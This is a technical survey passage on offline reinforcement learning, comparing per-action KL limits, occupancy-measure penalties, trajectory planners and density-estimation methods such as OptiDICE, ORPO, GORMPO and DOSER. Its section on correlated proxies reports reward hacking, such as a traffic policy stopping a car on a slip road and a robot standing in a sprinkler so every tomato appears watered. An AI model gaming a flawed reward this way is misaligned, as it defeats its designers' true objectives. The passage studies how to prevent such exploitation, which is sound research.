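A Lyapunov density model scores a step by the rarest state-action pair that must follow it. Other methods limit how often a policy visits each state, or how probable its whole trajectory is. Researchers who favour these limits argue that a policy does harm through the states it reaches, and that a limit on each action controls those states only indirectly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024; ICLR 2025) illustrates this with a simulated diabetes patient. One insulin-dosing policy differs from a standard controller mainly in giving slightly smaller doses more often, yet it leaves the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

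### The chain rule for trajectories

The probability of a trajectory shows how far small differences can carry a policy. Under policy π, it is

P_π = p₀(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

where p₀ gives the probability of each starting state. The behaviour policy's trajectory probability, P_β, has the same form with π_β in place of π. Both policies act in the same system, so dividing one probability by the other cancels the starting probabilities and the dynamics. Taking logarithms leaves

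log(P_π/P_β) = the sum over t of log[π(a_t | s_t)/π_β(a_t | s_t)]

The average of the left-hand side over π's own trajectories is the KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions. On the right, averaging over the action at each step gives the KL divergence between the two policies in that state. Therefore

KL(P_π, P_β) = the average over π's trajectories of the sum over t of KL(π(· | s_t), π_β(· | s_t))

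This chain rule is exact, and it holds even if the dynamics are random and unknown.

Pinsker's inequality turns the result into a statement about behaviour. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, is at most √(KL/2). With a divergence of 0.002 per step, the total after 100 steps is 0.2, so the distance is at most about 0.32. If the behaviour policy crashes in 1% of runs, the learned policy crashes in at most 33%. After 1,000 steps the total is 2 and the bound is 1, which is true of any two policies. (A sharper inequality, due to Bretagnolle and Huber, lowers it only to 0.93.)

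The bound weakens partly because policies really can drift this way. Suppose a vehicle shifts one centimetre left or right at every step, and the behaviour policy chooses each direction half the time. A policy that goes left 53.2% of the time has a divergence of about 0.002 per step. After 100 steps it is on average 6 cm to the left, well within the behaviour policy's usual spread. After 1,000 steps it is on average 64 cm to the left, further left than the behaviour policy ends up in about 98% of its runs.

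The average in the chain rule is over the states that the learned policy visits. Offline algorithms usually compute their penalty at recorded states instead, which doesn't give even this bound. Suppose one recorded state in 1,000 is a loading bay, where drivers had a 10% chance of staying put at each step. A policy that copies the drivers everywhere else but never leaves the bay has a divergence of 2.3 there, so its average over the dataset is about 0.002. Once the policy enters the bay, every further step adds 2.3 to the total divergence over the trajectory.

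The reverse divergence, KL(π_β, π), should be measured at recorded states, because its chain rule averages over the behaviour policy's trajectories. Behavioural cloning with the log loss keeps it small. But it is infinite if the learned policy gives zero probability to any action the behaviour policy took, so limiting it stops the learned policy from completely dropping the behaviour policy's bad actions.

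### Choosing visit frequencies directly

An algorithm can avoid adding up steps by treating the occupancy measure itself as the thing to optimise. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Its return is proportional to the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a). Not every d is achievable, since a policy can't spend time in a state without getting there. The condition is

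the sum over a of d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × p₀(s) + γ × the sum over (s̄, ā) of T(s | s̄, ā) × d(s̄, ā)

The left-hand side is the time spent in s, and the right-hand side counts trajectories that start in s and those that arrive from an earlier pair (s̄, ā). Any non-negative d that meets this flow condition is produced by some policy.

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *OptiDICE*, built an offline algorithm on this idea. It looks for the d that meets the flow condition and maximises

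the sum of d × r − α × the sum of d_D × f(d/d_D)

where d_D is the distribution of pairs in the dataset, α sets the strength of the penalty and f is a convex function such as f(w) = ½(w − 1)². The ratio w = d/d_D is 1 where the policy visits a pair exactly as often as the data do. In the loading-bay example, staying put in the bay makes up one record in 10,000. If the policy spends half its time doing this, w is 5,000 and the pair alone adds about 1,250α to the penalty. The average action penalty at recorded states was 0.002.

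The dynamics are unknown, but the algorithm can enforce the flow condition using recorded transitions. It introduces a number ν(s) for each state, which acts as a price on violating the condition there, and defines

e(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average of ν(s′) − ν(s)

With the quadratic f, the best ratio for a given ν is w = max(0, 1 + e/α). At α = 2, the policy should visit a state-action pair 1.5 times as often as the data do if e = 1, and avoid it if e = −3. Since ν depends only on states, the algorithm never has to estimate the value of an unrecorded action.

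*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual way to turn the ratios into a policy for continuous actions, behavioural cloning with each recorded action weighted by w. This step can undo some of the protection. *AlberDICE* (2023) considers several agents that each learn their own policy. If the best joint behaviour has several forms, weighted cloning can select joint actions that are absent from the data. For example, two robots in a corridor might pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but if each copies only its own recorded actions, they will choose opposite sides half the time.

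OptiDICE grew out of methods for evaluating a fixed policy from recorded data. *DualDICE* (2019) showed how to estimate the ratio w for such a policy without knowing the behaviour policy, by solving an optimisation problem whose solution has Bellman errors equal to the ratios. These estimators are harder to use while the policy is still changing. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) reports serious optimisation difficulties, partly because the new policy may choose actions very different from any in the stored data. *Average-DICE* (2025) proposes an estimator based on regression but leaves its use in policy training to future work.

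### Matching the long-run distribution with a model

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the usual value function and add a penalty on where the policy goes. Their objective is

λ × the average of Q(s, π(s)) − D(d_β, d_π)

Here d_β and d_π are the stationary distributions of the behaviour policy and the learned policy. They give the long-run share of time each policy spends on each state-action pair, without discounting. D is a distance between the two distributions. Yang and colleagues assume that the influence of the starting state eventually fades. This assumption fits a robot that keeps walking better than one whose run ends when it falls.

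The true d_π is unavailable offline, so they split the distance in two with the triangle inequality:

D(d_β, d_π) ≤ D(d_β, d_π in the model) + D(d_π in the model, d_π in reality)

They bound the second part by the average error of the learned dynamics model plus a term for how much the two policies' actions differ in recorded states.

Computing the first part directly would require long rollouts after every change to the policy. Yang and colleagues prove that single steps are enough. A distribution is stationary for a policy if one more step under that policy leaves it unchanged. The algorithm can take a recorded state-action pair, predict the next state with the model, choose the next action with the policy, and compare the resulting pairs with the recorded ones. If no suitable test function distinguishes the two groups, the dataset's distribution is also the policy's long-run distribution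 in the model.

In practice, a discriminator network learns to separate recorded pairs from the policy's pairs, and the policy learns to produce pairs that the discriminator can't separate from the recorded ones. This replaces the theorem's distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is easier to use but less sensitive to slight, steady drift. The theorem's test functions are long-run values, so they can magnify such drift. A discriminator that compares single steps may barely distinguish a policy that moves left 53.2% of the time from the recorded data.

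The paper calls this algorithm SDM-GAN and compares it with reruns of earlier methods. The averages below come from its scores on nine locomotion datasets, three mazes and four tasks for a simulated robot hand.

| Method | Locomotion | Mazes | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL (conservative Q-learning) | 49.0 | 41.6 | 46.9 |
| TD3+BC | 68.4 | 53.5 | 7.0 |
| OptiDICE | 54.9 | 126.4 | 22.0 |
| SDM-GAN | 61.8 | 119.7 | 71.9 |

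These scores come from older versions of the D4RL datasets, so they are not comparable with those of newer algorithms. On locomotion, the simple action penalty in TD3+BC did better than both methods that limit visits. In the mazes, both scored more than twice as high as TD3+BC. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the maze data came from a controller whose choices depended on more than the current state, so a policy that sees only the current state can't copy them properly. This explanation doesn't involve drift. They attribute OptiDICE's weakness on the robot hand to its cloning step, which is difficult with many dimensions and little data.

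Removing the stationary-distribution penalty from SDM-GAN hurt performance, especially in the mazes and on the robot hand. Mixing in model-generated transitions helped, and a mixture with 50% real data beat one with 80% on 11 of 16 datasets. But none of the paper's ablations replaces the penalty with an action penalty while keeping everything else the same. SDM-GAN also has a more flexible policy than TD3+BC, so its higher scores can't be taken entirely as evidence for limiting visited states.

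### Planning with models of whole trajectories

A generative model of trajectories makes it possible to search for good plans among those that resemble the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, which converts each dimension of each state and action into a token, the unit of text in a language model, and learns to predict each token from those before it. *Bootstrapped Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that each step also gets one token for the reward and one for the rewards still to come. A robot with 12 state dimensions and three action dimensions therefore needs 17 tokens per step.

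The Trajectory Transformer plans with beam search, which extends several sequences at once and keeps the most promising. It favours sequences with high predicted rewards, whereas beam search in language models usually keeps the most probable ones. In 2021, its results were competitive with the best offline methods.

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates all the states and actions of a plan together. During denoising, it keeps the first state fixed at the robot's current state and fills in the rest of the plan, as an image model fills in the missing part of a photograph. A second network predicts the plan's return and guides each denoising step towards plans with higher predicted returns.

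Both models can reject combinations of steps that would each pass a single-step check, such as the ten left turns in a row in the junction example. A model of whole trajectories would almost never generate that sequence unless the search for reward led it to. Decision Transformer predicts only actions, given a target return. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) similarly says that the earlier states and actions in its input keep it from straying far from the recorded behaviour.

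Neither a short plan's high likelihood nor a density limit on each of its steps guarantees that the plan can continue safely. In Kang and colleagues' integer example, half the recorded trajectories went left and half went right, so a model of three-step plans assigns the two routes equal probability. Only a model of four-step plans distinguishes them, giving the left-hand route a probability of 1/2 and each of the 13 possible endings on the right a probability of 1/26.

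Planning over whole trajectories can also favor actions that do well only by luck. The dynamics cancel in the chain rule, but they remain in the likelihood of a single trajectory. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1, while another always gives 5. A planner that searches over outcomes as well as actions can find a fairly likely trajectory with a reward of 10 and choose the first action.

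Guidance by predicted return can also trade off likelihood against reward. A planner that samples trajectories in proportion to P(τ) × exp(J(τ)/α), where J is the predicted return, uses the same formula as the KL policy in the three-action example, with trajectories in place of actions. Overestimating the return of a one-in-a-million trajectory by 14α is enough to offset its low probability. Some later planners avoid a separate return predictor. *SkillDiffuser* (2023) instead gives the generator the desired behaviour as an input, which is called classifier-free guidance. This removes one estimate whose errors could mislead the search, but a designer can still request a return that no recorded trajectory achieved.

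*Diffusion Model for Planning* (2024), a systematic review, contrasts Diffuser with Diffusion-QL, which represents a policy with a diffusion model and guides it with a value function. Leading methods from 2025 and 2026 still use generative models, but often for narrower outputs. Flow Actor-Critic generates single actions, and Latent Policy Barrier generates short action sequences. Neither limits the likelihood of a whole trajectory of states and actions.

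### A test on flawed rewards

The clearest comparison of action limits with visit limits concerns a different kind of model exploitation, in which the reward is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a trusted base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. Unlike an offline algorithm, the algorithm in this setting can run its policy freely in a simulator and measure which states and actions it visits.

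Let r be the correlation, and let μ_π and μ_base be the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy. Measure each policy's reward in standard deviations of the base policy's rewards. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²(μ_π, μ_base))]

The χ² divergence is the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 over the pairs the new policy visits. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out reward hacking. The guarantee also requires the new policy to avoid every pair the base policy never visits. In some problems, no policy can raise the bound above zero.

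Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak in the worst case. They derive the lowest true gain that any reward with the given correlation could produce:

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the first case above, this gives 0.8 instead of 0.5, and in the second, −0.24 instead of −0.25. In the reported experiments, policies trained on this objective have better worst-case returns than those trained with the original method.

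Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give such a guarantee in every environment. In their construction, the base policy leaves a good state with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the new policy leaves with twice that probability. The proxy reward is wrongly higher in the state they move to. At γ = 0.99, the policies leave with probabilities of 1% and 2% per step. The divergence between them is only 0.004, but the new policy spends a third less time in the good state.

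The environment in the theorem is chosen after the penalty is fixed, so the theorem doesn't show that action limits fail in any particular environment. The chain rule bounds the KL divergence between two occupancy measures by the discounted sum of the per-step divergences along the new policy's trajectories. A tight enough action limit therefore also limits how much the distribution of visited states can change, but it must be tighter for longer effective horizons.

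Their algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), trains a discriminator to estimate the ratio μ_π/μ_base from runs of both policies. It then subtracts a penalty proportional to this ratio from the proxy reward at each step. The experiments include four control problems:

- In a traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true objective is a short commute. The hacking policy stops a car on the slip road so that motorway traffic can flow freely.
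- In a pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In the diabetes simulation, the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty type at its best strength. Higher rewards are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

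| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action penalty, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State visits, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| State-action visits, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
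| State-action visits, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Penalising state-action visits beat penalising actions in all four problems. The difference was largest for glucose, where no strength of action penalty improved on the base policy, while the χ² penalty on state-action visits achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, every method was far below the level reached by training on the true reward. For traffic, action penalties worked well, and the χ² penalty on state visits alone did worse than either action penalty. The KL penalty on state visits had a good median for traffic, −1.34, but its results varied greatly between runs.

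The penalty's strength matters as much as its type. In the glucose task, the χ² penalty on state-action visits beat the base policy at three of the seven strengths tested. At the highest strength, where the policy should have stayed closest to the base policy, the median was −113.3, compared with −72.6 for the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength for each type using the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy couldn't do. The results are good evidence that visit penalties can work where action penalties don't, but weaker evidence that a designer would find the right strength.

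### Penalties on each token

Developers who train language models on human preferences face the same problem, because the learned reward model is a proxy for those preferences. A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each token, based on how much more probable the new model makes that token than the original model does. Here the action is the next token and the state is all the text so far. By the chain rule, the sum of the per-token KL divergences, averaged over the new model's own responses, equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses.

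Language models also don't have the gap between actions and visits that appeared in the glucose simulation, because adding a given token to a given text always has the same result, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that under these conditions the discounted sum of per-token KL divergences equals the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. Their fifth experiment, on a small language model, therefore compares only the type of divergence, χ² or KL. The χ² penalty reached a median true reward of 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the original model and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The KL penalty was less consistent, and one of its five runs won only 12% of comparisons with the original model.

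Some researchers consider the KL limit too strict for language models, as others do for offline reinforcement learning. In *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, Wang and Ge (2026) replace it with a support constraint based on a density estimate when training a model to answer hotel reviews. Human judges preferred their system 71.8% of the time, but it also includes three other changes, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

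Per-token and visit penalties are no longer equal when a model uses tools or talks to people over several turns. Outcomes are then random, and different actions can lead to the same situation. The chain rule still holds for complete transcripts, but two models with very different transcripts may leave a computer's files in the same condition. Laidlaw and colleagues expect limits on actions and limits on visits to diverge as developers train more models for this kind of work.

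## How reliable density estimates are

A language model gives an exact probability for every token, so developers can compute a penalty without estimating a density. Designers of robots and medical controllers have to learn a density from recordings. Whether they limit single steps or whole trajectories, they assume that a learned model is accurate where the estimated density is high. This assumption can fail because the estimate is wrong or because even the true density is a poor guide to the model's accuracy.

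### High densities for unfamiliar images

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether density models give lower density to unfamiliar images. The researchers trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the density it gave to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

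The new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits. The flow therefore assigned a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, even though it had trained on CIFAR-10. A variational autoencoder and a model that predicts images pixel by pixel also assigned the house numbers a higher density. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers.

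Part of the explanation is that the unfamiliar images vary less. Suppose the training data follow a standard bell curve in each of 14 dimensions, and some unfamiliar inputs have the same centre but half the spread. The unfamiliar inputs lie closer to the peak, so their log-density is 5.25 higher on average, which corresponds to a density about 190 times as high. In 3,072 dimensions, the same difference in spread raises the average log-density by 1,152.

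Later researchers proposed other explanations. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) finds that simpler images tend to get higher densities. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that the density forms sharp peaks around simple data, but that these peaks occupy so little volume that the model almost never generates such data. Its test therefore requires both a high density and a region with enough volume. *Resultant* (2024) still describes the fundamental cause as unresolved.

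The problem may be less serious for robots that measure joint angles and speeds directly. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested normalising flows on 47 tabular datasets and found that they rarely rated anomalies as more likely than normal data. They attribute the difference between tabular and image data to the number of dimensions and the correlations between them. A short list of joint angles probably resembles tabular data more than an image, but there is less reason to trust densities that a controller estimates directly from camera images.

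### How a change of scale reverses the order

Even a perfect density estimate depends on how the designer measures the data. Suppose 40% of a warehouse vehicle's records are spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres from the nearest shelf, and the other 60% between 2 and 14 metres. The density is 0.2 per metre at a distance of 1 metre and 0.05 per metre at 10 metres, so a threshold of 0.1 permits the vehicle to be 1 metre from a shelf but not 10.

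If an engineer stores the natural logarithm of the distance x instead, the change-of-variables formula divides the old density by the logarithm's slope, 1/x. The new density is therefore x times the old one.

| Distance from shelf | Density per metre | Density on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 metres | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The order of the densities has reversed, although the vehicle and its records are the same. A threshold of 0.3 on the log scale permits 10 metres but not 1 metre. The logarithm compresses long distances, so the records there become denser. Switching from metres to feet would not reverse the order, because it multiplies every density by the same factor.

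Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that with unlimited data, a test for anomalies should give the same answer in any coordinates that preserve the information. Density thresholds do not meet this requirement. For example, if the engineer records each distance as its percentile among all recorded distances, the density is 1 everywhere, so no threshold can separate common distances from rare ones. They also show how to give each point almost any density by changing the coordinates along only one dimension. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) presents another case in which a search for low-density points fails after a change of coordinates.

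A designer can reply that the learned model also receives its inputs in particular coordinates. A network that receives distances in metres may generalise well between distances a few centimetres apart, so density per metre may be a fair guide to where the network has enough examples. This is an assumption about the network, and Le Lan and Dinh want designers to state such assumptions explicitly.

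The choice of coordinates affects some density limits less than others. With a finite set of actions, π_β(a | s) is a probability and doesn't depend on any scale. With continuous actions, it is a density that depends on the scale of the actions but not on how the state is measured. The joint density of state and action depends on both.

### Typicality, ratios and disagreement

One way to handle misleadingly high densities is to reject inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a typicality test, which accepts inputs whose log-density is close to the average for the training data. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where a plain density threshold had failed.

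For a controller, this typicality test can reject the wrong states. If a vehicle's recorded speeds follow a bell curve, the log-density at the average speed is 0.5 higher than the average log-density. A test with a tolerance below 0.5 would therefore reject the average speed, although more records lie near it than near any other speed. Le Lan and Dinh also show that typicality depends on coordinates. If the speeds are converted to percentiles, every point has the same density and therefore passes.

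A likelihood ratio compares the density with a second density, p₀, that represents general background features:

score(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains the background model on randomly altered copies of the training data. Features that survive the alteration affect both densities and largely cancel in the ratio. On genetic sequences, the method reached an AUROC of 0.755. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing would give 0.5. The ratio did better than the plain density but still ranked about a quarter of such pairs wrongly.

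Ratios also solve the coordinate problem, since a change of scale multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, so the factor cancels. The visit ratios in OptiDICE and ORPO have this advantage. But the designer must still choose the second density, and background is harder to define for a robot's state than for a photograph.

Ensemble disagreement measures the model's reliability more directly than density does, and it doesn't require a density estimate. However, the models in an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an ensemble of five models on a simple task where a controller moves along a line. The ensemble often classified unfamiliar actions as familiar, which the paper attributes to the ensemble's failure to distinguish uncertainty due to lack of data from randomness. The entropy calculation in Seo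 and colleagues' safety filter is designed to separate the two.

### GORMPO: a density penalty on imagined steps

Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, tested whether better density estimates lead to better policies. Their algorithm, GORMPO, trains a policy on short rollouts from a learned dynamics model, as MOPO does, but its penalty depends on data density instead of model uncertainty. For each imagined step, it estimates the joint density p of the predicted next state s′ and the action a, and computes

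u(s′, a) = tanh(max(0, τ − log p(s′, a)))

The reward for that step becomes r̂ − λu, where r̂ is the predicted reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. The threshold τ is the log-density that 99% of held-out records exceed. A step above the threshold is not penalized. Below it, u is the tanh of the shortfall in log-density, which keeps u below 1. A shortfall of 0.1 gives u = 0.10, a shortfall of 1 gives 0.76, and a shortfall of 3 gives 0.995. On the medical data, this bounded penalty worked much better than one that kept growing.

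The penalty checks the predicted next state, so it can miss errors in the prediction itself, such as the predicted jump to safety in Seo and colleagues' car example. Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that their density measures data coverage, not the dynamics model's accuracy.

Their theory turns the link between density and accuracy into an explicit assumption: the model's error at any pair is at most a constant C times the average penalty u there, plus a fixed error ε_approx. If λ = γcC, where c is the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ, then for every policy

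true return ≥ penalised return in the model − (γcε_approx + λε_density + ε_reward)/(1 − γ)

Here ε_density is the largest error in the estimated log-density at any pair, and ε_reward is the largest error in the predicted reward. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, a density error of 0.1 lowers the guaranteed return by 5, and an error of 1 lowers it by 50. If the maximum reward is 1 per step, the highest possible return is 100.

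A second result compares the learned policy with the best policy that mostly avoids low densities. The density error can account for a gap of up to 4λε_density/(1 − γ), which is 20 when ε_density is 0.1.

Tumay and colleagues point out that nobody can check the assumption about ε_density, because the true density is unknown. Their estimates show that the assumption is also hard to satisfy. On held-out data from the hopping robot, the average negative log-density ranged from about −8 for one estimator to about 355,000 for another. The second figure is only a rough bound, but estimates this far apart cannot all be close to the true density.

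### Five estimators on patients and robots

GORMPO can use any density estimator, and Tumay and colleagues compared kernel density estimation, a variational autoencoder, a normalising flow, a diffusion model and a neural ODE. A neural ODE is a normalising flow that transforms the data continuously instead of in separate steps.

One test of detection added noise to recorded states and actions, shifted the noisy copies by a chosen distance, and measured how well each estimator separated them from the originals. These artificial anomalies are easier to label than errors in imagined rollouts, but may not resemble those errors.

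The medical data came from 379 patients who had a mechanical pump because their hearts could not pump enough blood. The policies had to lower the pump's support while keeping the patient stable. Tumay and colleagues evaluated the policies in a learned simulator, so the results do not establish clinical safety. The pump's manufacturer helped fund the study and employs one of the authors.

The neural ODE was the best detector on the medical data, and the GORMPO version that used it had the highest reward and the fewest abrupt pump changes of the GORMPO versions. The version with the normalising flow had the best score for lowering support of all the methods tested. A rival method kept patients more stable but did little to lower support, so no method was best on all three measures.

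The variational autoencoder and the diffusion model detected artificially shifted data almost as well as the neural ODE, but during policy training their penalties stayed near zero and did little to discourage unsafe actions. Good results on the detection test therefore did not show that a detector would respond to the rollouts the policy learned from.

For the robot experiments, Tumay and colleagues randomly discarded 40% to 48% of the records in one region of actions and rewards in each of three D4RL datasets. This removed 22% to 27.5% of each dataset. They added the density penalty to the existing algorithms MBPO, which uses short rollouts without a penalty, and MOBILE, which already penalises disagreement in an ensemble. The table shows average scores over three training runs for the four neural estimators.

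| Robot | Base algorithm | No density penalty | Autoencoder | Flow | Diffusion | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | MBPO | 63.7 | 89.9 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 80.3 |
| HalfCheetah | MOBILE | 104.0 | 106.0 | 104.6 | 103.0 | 104.8 |
| Hopper | MBPO | 4.8 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 5.1 |
| Hopper | MOBILE | 95.2 | 113.0 | 95.5 | 113.0 | 112.9 |
| Walker2d | MBPO | 3.2 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
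| Walker2d | MOBILE | 116.0 | 117.0 | 118.0 | 117.0 | 49.2 |

On HalfCheetah, the variational autoencoder was the most consistent detector and produced the best policies. But a penalty from any of the estimators greatly improved MBPO, even one from the diffusion model, which had the worst AUROC, so having some penalty mattered more than having the best detector.

On Hopper, the flow was the best detector but barely improved MOBILE's score, while the diffusion model raised it by 18 points. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model helped because its very low density estimates kept the penalty near its maximum. If so, the penalty hardly distinguished familiar steps from unfamiliar ones, and the result is better evidence for general pessimism than for density estimation.

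They conclude that better detection generally leads to better policies when dynamics are stable, and that harsher penalties from poor density models can work better when dynamics are uncertain. Their evidence is that HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, while Hopper and Walker2d episodes end at varying times that the model predicts poorly.

Walker2d does not fit this pattern well. Its dynamics are also uncertain by this measure, but the flow, which was the best detector, also produced the best policy. The flow's lead over the other good versions with MOBILE is smaller than the variation between training runs. The conclusion about uncertain dynamics is therefore based mainly on one robot, with three runs per method, and plain MOBILE's scores on that robot varied widely.

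The density penalty can also hurt performance, as the neural ODE's score of 49.2 on Walker2d shows. On the three ordinary medium-quality datasets, MOBILE averages 89.8 without a density penalty and 89.6 with the autoencoder's penalty. The penalty seems most useful when the data are sparse and the base algorithm has no other protection.

Detection also depends on the threshold. Kernel density estimation often ranked familiar robot data above unfamiliar data, but its threshold was so poorly set that its classifications were little better than chance. The neural ODE's threshold flagged nearly all the unfamiliar data but also rejected about half the familiar data. Tumay and colleagues chose λ by running policies in the simulator, which a designer with only recorded data could not do.

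### Detecting unfamiliar actions by removing noise

Wang and colleagues use a diffusion model without estimating a density. Their algorithm, DOSER, adds noise to an action, uses the model to remove the noise in one step, and measures the distance between the result and the original action. A model trained on recorded actions tends to restore familiar actions accurately and unfamiliar ones poorly.

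This score worked much better than GORMPO's diffusion-based density, which combines many noise-removal steps into an approximate bound. When Wang and colleagues added moderate noise to recorded actions, DOSER's AUROC was 0.96. But with a threshold that flagged about 1% of the familiar actions, it detected only 58% of the altered ones, compared with 97% when the noise was twice as large.

The score is still closely related to density. On an artificial dataset with a known density, its correlation with the negative log-density was 0.97. The score also depends on the choice of coordinates, because rescaling one action dimension changes the distances.

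For an unfamiliar action, DOSER then predicts the next state with a dynamics model and uses a second diffusion model to test whether that state is familiar. If the state is familiar and worth at least as much as the state reached by the best familiar action, DOSER treats the action as beneficial. Otherwise, it pushes the action's value towards the lowest possible return.

Suppose the best familiar action has a value of 10 and leads to a state worth 9, while an unfamiliar action leads to a familiar state worth 11. A density limit on the action alone would reject the unfamiliar action. DOSER instead adds the difference between the two states, 2, to the familiar action's value of 10 and multiplies the sum by 0.9, which gives the unfamiliar action a target value of 10.8.

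DOSER averages 93.2 on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets. It averages 92.1 if it still penalises only harmful unfamiliar actions but gives no bonus, and 91.6 if it penalises all unfamiliar actions equally. Most of its performance therefore comes from detecting unfamiliar actions well and penalising them in the ordinary way.

The extra prediction can also hurt performance. With a poorly trained dynamics model, DOSER did worse on one dataset than the version that penalised every unfamiliar action. The thresholds also needed tuning. On some datasets, Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the training errors, which classifies a fifth of the recorded actions as unfamiliar.

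They prove that the error in DOSER's value estimates is at most

γ/(1 − γ) × [Q_max × (C₁ε_dyn + C₂ε_det) + ηδ_V]

where Q_max is the highest possible return, ε_dyn is the error in the dynamics model, ε_det is the probability of misclassifying an action, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The last term comes from the bonus, with η = 0.9 and δ_V the difference in state values. At γ = 0.99, a detection term C₂ε_det of 0.01 already allows an error of 0.99 × Q_max, almost the whole range if rewards start at zero.

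The proof also assumes that small detection errors change the policy only slightly. This assumption is doubtful when a policy chooses the highest-valued action, because one misclassified action can become the new highest-valued one.

### How an estimation error spreads

The effect of an error in a density estimate depends on which limit is used. The table assumes that every estimated log-density is wrong by at most ε and that the dynamics and calculations are exact.

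| Limit | Largest resulting error | Effect of one wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step density constraint | ε at each check | Misjudges that step |
| Log-likelihood of a plan, summed over H steps | H × ε | Changes the total each time the plan includes that pair |
| GORMPO's penalty in a value function | λε/(1 − γ) | Changes the values of earlier steps that may lead there |
| Lyapunov density model without a discount | ε | Can change every earlier step in full |

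An error in a local check does not spread to other estimates, but the controller still acts on the result. If the check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly accepting an unfamiliar action at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one such mistake in 1,000 steps is 63%. A planner that searches for high rewards can raise the error rate by selecting actions that the check wrongly accepts.

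Summing log-densities along a plan also sums their errors. An error of 0.1 per step becomes 10 over 100 steps, which changes the estimated likelihood by a factor of about 22,000.

One missed penalty affects the value function less when the misjudged state-action pair is further in the future or less likely to be reached. But if GORMPO with λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 misses a penalty of u = 1 at every step, the errors add up to as much as 50. Density errors at pairs well above the threshold have no effect, because the penalty is zero either way.

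A Lyapunov density model takes a maximum over time instead of a sum, so errors in the density estimates at different steps do not add up. But an error at the rarest unavoidable state-action pair carries back in full to every earlier step, while errors at more common pairs may have no effect. Fitting the model adds further errors, which Kang and colleagues bound separately.

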